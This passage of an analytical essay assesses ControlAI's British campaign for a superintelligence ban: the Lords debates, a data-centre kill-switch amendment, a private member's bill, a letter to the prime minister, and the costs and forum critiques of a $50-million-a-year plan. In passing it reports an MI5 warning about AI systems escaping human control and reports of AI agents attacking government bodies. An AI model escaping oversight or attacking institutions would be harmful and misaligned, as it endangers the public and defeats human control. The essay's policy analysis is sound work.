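Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened the 8 January debate on how the government would keep advanced AI controllable. He thanked ControlAI for its support "in preparing this speech", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record. He asked the government to recognise the extinction threat, prevent superintelligence from being built in Britain and champion an international prohibition, all of which ControlAI wants. Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, credited ControlAI's briefings for her understanding that no technical solution was in sight.

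On 29 January Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence. He and Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, thanked ControlAI for its support, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript of the debate (2026).

ControlAI clearly helped, but the debates may have happened without it. Lord Fairfax had a long-standing interest in AI and had spoken about its dangers two years earlier. The head of MI5 had also recently warned about AI systems that might escape human control, which gave Lord Fairfax a new reason to raise the subject. The case for crediting ControlAI is stronger for the moratorium debate, because its subject was so close to ControlAI's own demand.

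Nine of the twelve peers who spoke before the minister on 8 January are on ControlAI's list of supporters, though some may have signed afterwards. Speeches like theirs can count towards the 21 public declarations, so the debates and the declarations probably overlap as achievements. A declaration counts if it comes after a briefing, whether or not the briefing caused it.

Only four of the ten people who spoke before the minister on 29 January are on the list. Five of the ten supported some kind of halt. The other five included Lord Tarassenko, who thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, and Baroness Neville-Jones, who thought it desirable but impossible in the short term while Donald Trump was president. The ministers who replied to the two debates defended the existing policy of using current regulators to regulate most AI where people use it, and promised no new law.

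### The bill and the letter

ControlAI's role in the legislation that followed is much easier to establish. In March 2026 it worked with Sobel on an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the proposal, which would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it, but the Commons had not considered it by early May.

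Sobel then took up a full ban on artificial superintelligence. UK Parliament (2026) lists his motion for 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a short slot to propose a new law. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported that ControlAI had drafted the bill and published it the day before.

The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, says the bill would also restrict the steps leading up to superintelligence, create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a global ban. The summary notes that private members' bills very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

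On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026), *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*. ControlAI published the letter and presumably organised it, though Stan does not say who wrote it.

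The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the campaign statement, because its signatories asked for one. It had about three-quarters as many signatories as the statement had Westminster supporters in May. It shows that many supporters of the statement were also willing to call for a ban, but not exactly how many, because some signatories, such as Baroness Benjamin, are not on ControlAI's list.

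The government refused to back the bill. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was "exploring" narrower measures on national security instead. A second reading was due on 13 November, but without the government's support the bill had little chance of becoming law.

At the 2026 Labour Party conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the necessary energy and data centres and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there. A technology lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought Narayan was overstating the law. The copyright owner can sue if a model is trained on unlicensed material, but the training is unlikely to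 be a crime.

Burnham has promised to put AI "centre stage" at the G20 and develop a global code for it. That partly matches what the letter asked for, though it falls short of a ban. ControlAI was also only one of several sources of pressure. Breese also points to an Anthropic researcher's resignation over safety and to reports that AI agents had attacked government bodies in Australia, Canada and the US.

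ControlAI has had far more success with backbenchers and peers than with ministers, who largely decide what becomes law. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

### The plan to spend $50 million a year

Miotti and colleagues estimate that ControlAI would have about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban in the next few years with a budget of $50 million a year, and about a 30% chance with $500 million a year.

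On these figures, the first $50 million a year adds 10 percentage points, at $5 million per point. The next $450 million a year adds 20 points, at $22.5 million each, so the extra money is four and a half times less effective. The $50 million is the central estimate in a range of $30 million to $80 million, or $3 million to $8 million per point. If the campaign took three years, each of the first 10 points would cost $15 million in total on the central estimate.

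They think $50 million could be enough because almost nobody wants to die, so a campaign against extinction would not face the organised opposition that most political campaigns do. They say other campaigns on major issues have had budgets at least ten times as large, but their own examples are only roughly four to eight times as large: about $185 million on marijuana legalisation, $220 million on a Californian ballot measure and $400 million on abortion. In the Lords debate, several peers took the danger seriously and still rejected a moratorium, which suggests that people can oppose such a campaign without being indifferent to extinction.

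Advertising would take a large part of the money. At $23 per thousand views, $16 million buys about 700 million views, and at $3 it buys 5.3 billion. At the average YouTube price of $9, it buys about 1.8 billion, or nearly seven for each American adult. Miotti and colleagues would probably concentrate on a smaller group, because they think people need to see each message at least seven to ten times to remember it. In their cautious example, 800 million views would reach a tenth of American adults about 30 times each.

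They also assume that 60% of advertising spending would go to the US. Their target of about 2 billion American views suggests that the $16 million is only the American share. If so, the worldwide total would be around $27 million, more than half the budget.

The advertising is a weak point in the plan, because ControlAI's British results came mainly from briefings. lgonza estimates that the more than 10,000 emails from the public brought in only five to ten supporters. Advertising might do more in the US, where ControlAI has more subscribers and hopes to influence elections as well as individual lawmakers. But the British results are much better evidence for hiring more people to brief politicians than for buying billions of views.

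### Objections on LessWrong

Readers on LessWrong, where Miotti and colleagues posted the plan, quickly criticized its probabilities. The original title claimed a 10% chance of a ban for $50 million a year, but the authors admitted in a footnote that they had produced the figures "mostly by gut feeling". One reader called the title clickbait and asked why the chance at the higher budget should be 30% and not 3% or 0.3%.

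One author replied that two of them had made separate guesses and arrived at similar numbers. Their agreement is not strong confirmation, because the two are colleagues who run the same campaign. The author added that he had considered the main obstacles one by one but had not simply multiplied the probabilities, because adding steps to such a calculation can make the answer arbitrarily low. The authors changed the title, and the critic withdrew a negative vote.

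The footnote lists six conditions for success:

- ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing very fast.
- Its lower estimates, such as the number of views per dollar, hold up.
- The approach works at this scale, and donors keep paying if a ban takes longer than a year.
- Superintelligence becomes one of the ten most prominent political issues in the US and two or three other major countries.
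- Governments act on the actual extinction risk instead of adopting ineffective measures.
- The US, China and other major powers join the ban, or the countries that do join can deter the rest.

For all six conditions to have a 10% chance of being met, their chances would have to average about 68%, given that the earlier ones had been met. At 50% each, the combined chance would be 1.6%. If two of them had only a 30% chance, the combined chance would be below 10% even if the other four were certain. The last condition alone could easily be that unlikely.

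Another reader asked for a record, such as annual reports, showing that ControlAI had usually predicted its costs and results correctly. Others thought this was unreasonable to ask of a young non-profit, and pointed out that people on the forum often use rough probabilities to express confidence. But a donor considering $50 million has good reason to want such a record, and ControlAI could start one by publishing what its 2025 results cost and what it expects to achieve next year.

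Miotti expects new staff to be at least as productive as the first few, because they inherit a tested method and each supporter makes the next easier to win. There is some support for this in Canada, where one employee briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, but the slowdown in British signatures counts against it.

A more fundamental objection is that the campaign could make things worse. One reader argued that earlier warnings about AI helped inspire the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that politicians who learn how powerful superintelligence could be may want it for themselves. One of the plan's authors answered that entrepreneurs and researchers had done what their jobs led them to do, while decisions in democracies involve many people and should favour caution. He also said he knew of no plan for a lasting ban that didn't depend on mass awareness. That reply will persuade people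 who already think a ban is the only way to survive, but it doesn't show that awareness would lead to a ban.

In the Lords debate on the moratorium, one speaker reacted in the way the critics fear. Lord Markham, a Conservative, accepted that superintelligence was dangerous and concluded that whoever built it first would probably "take all". He was more worried about North Korea or al-Qaeda building it first than about the West developing it. However, he objected to a one-sided moratorium, and ControlAI is asking for an international one.
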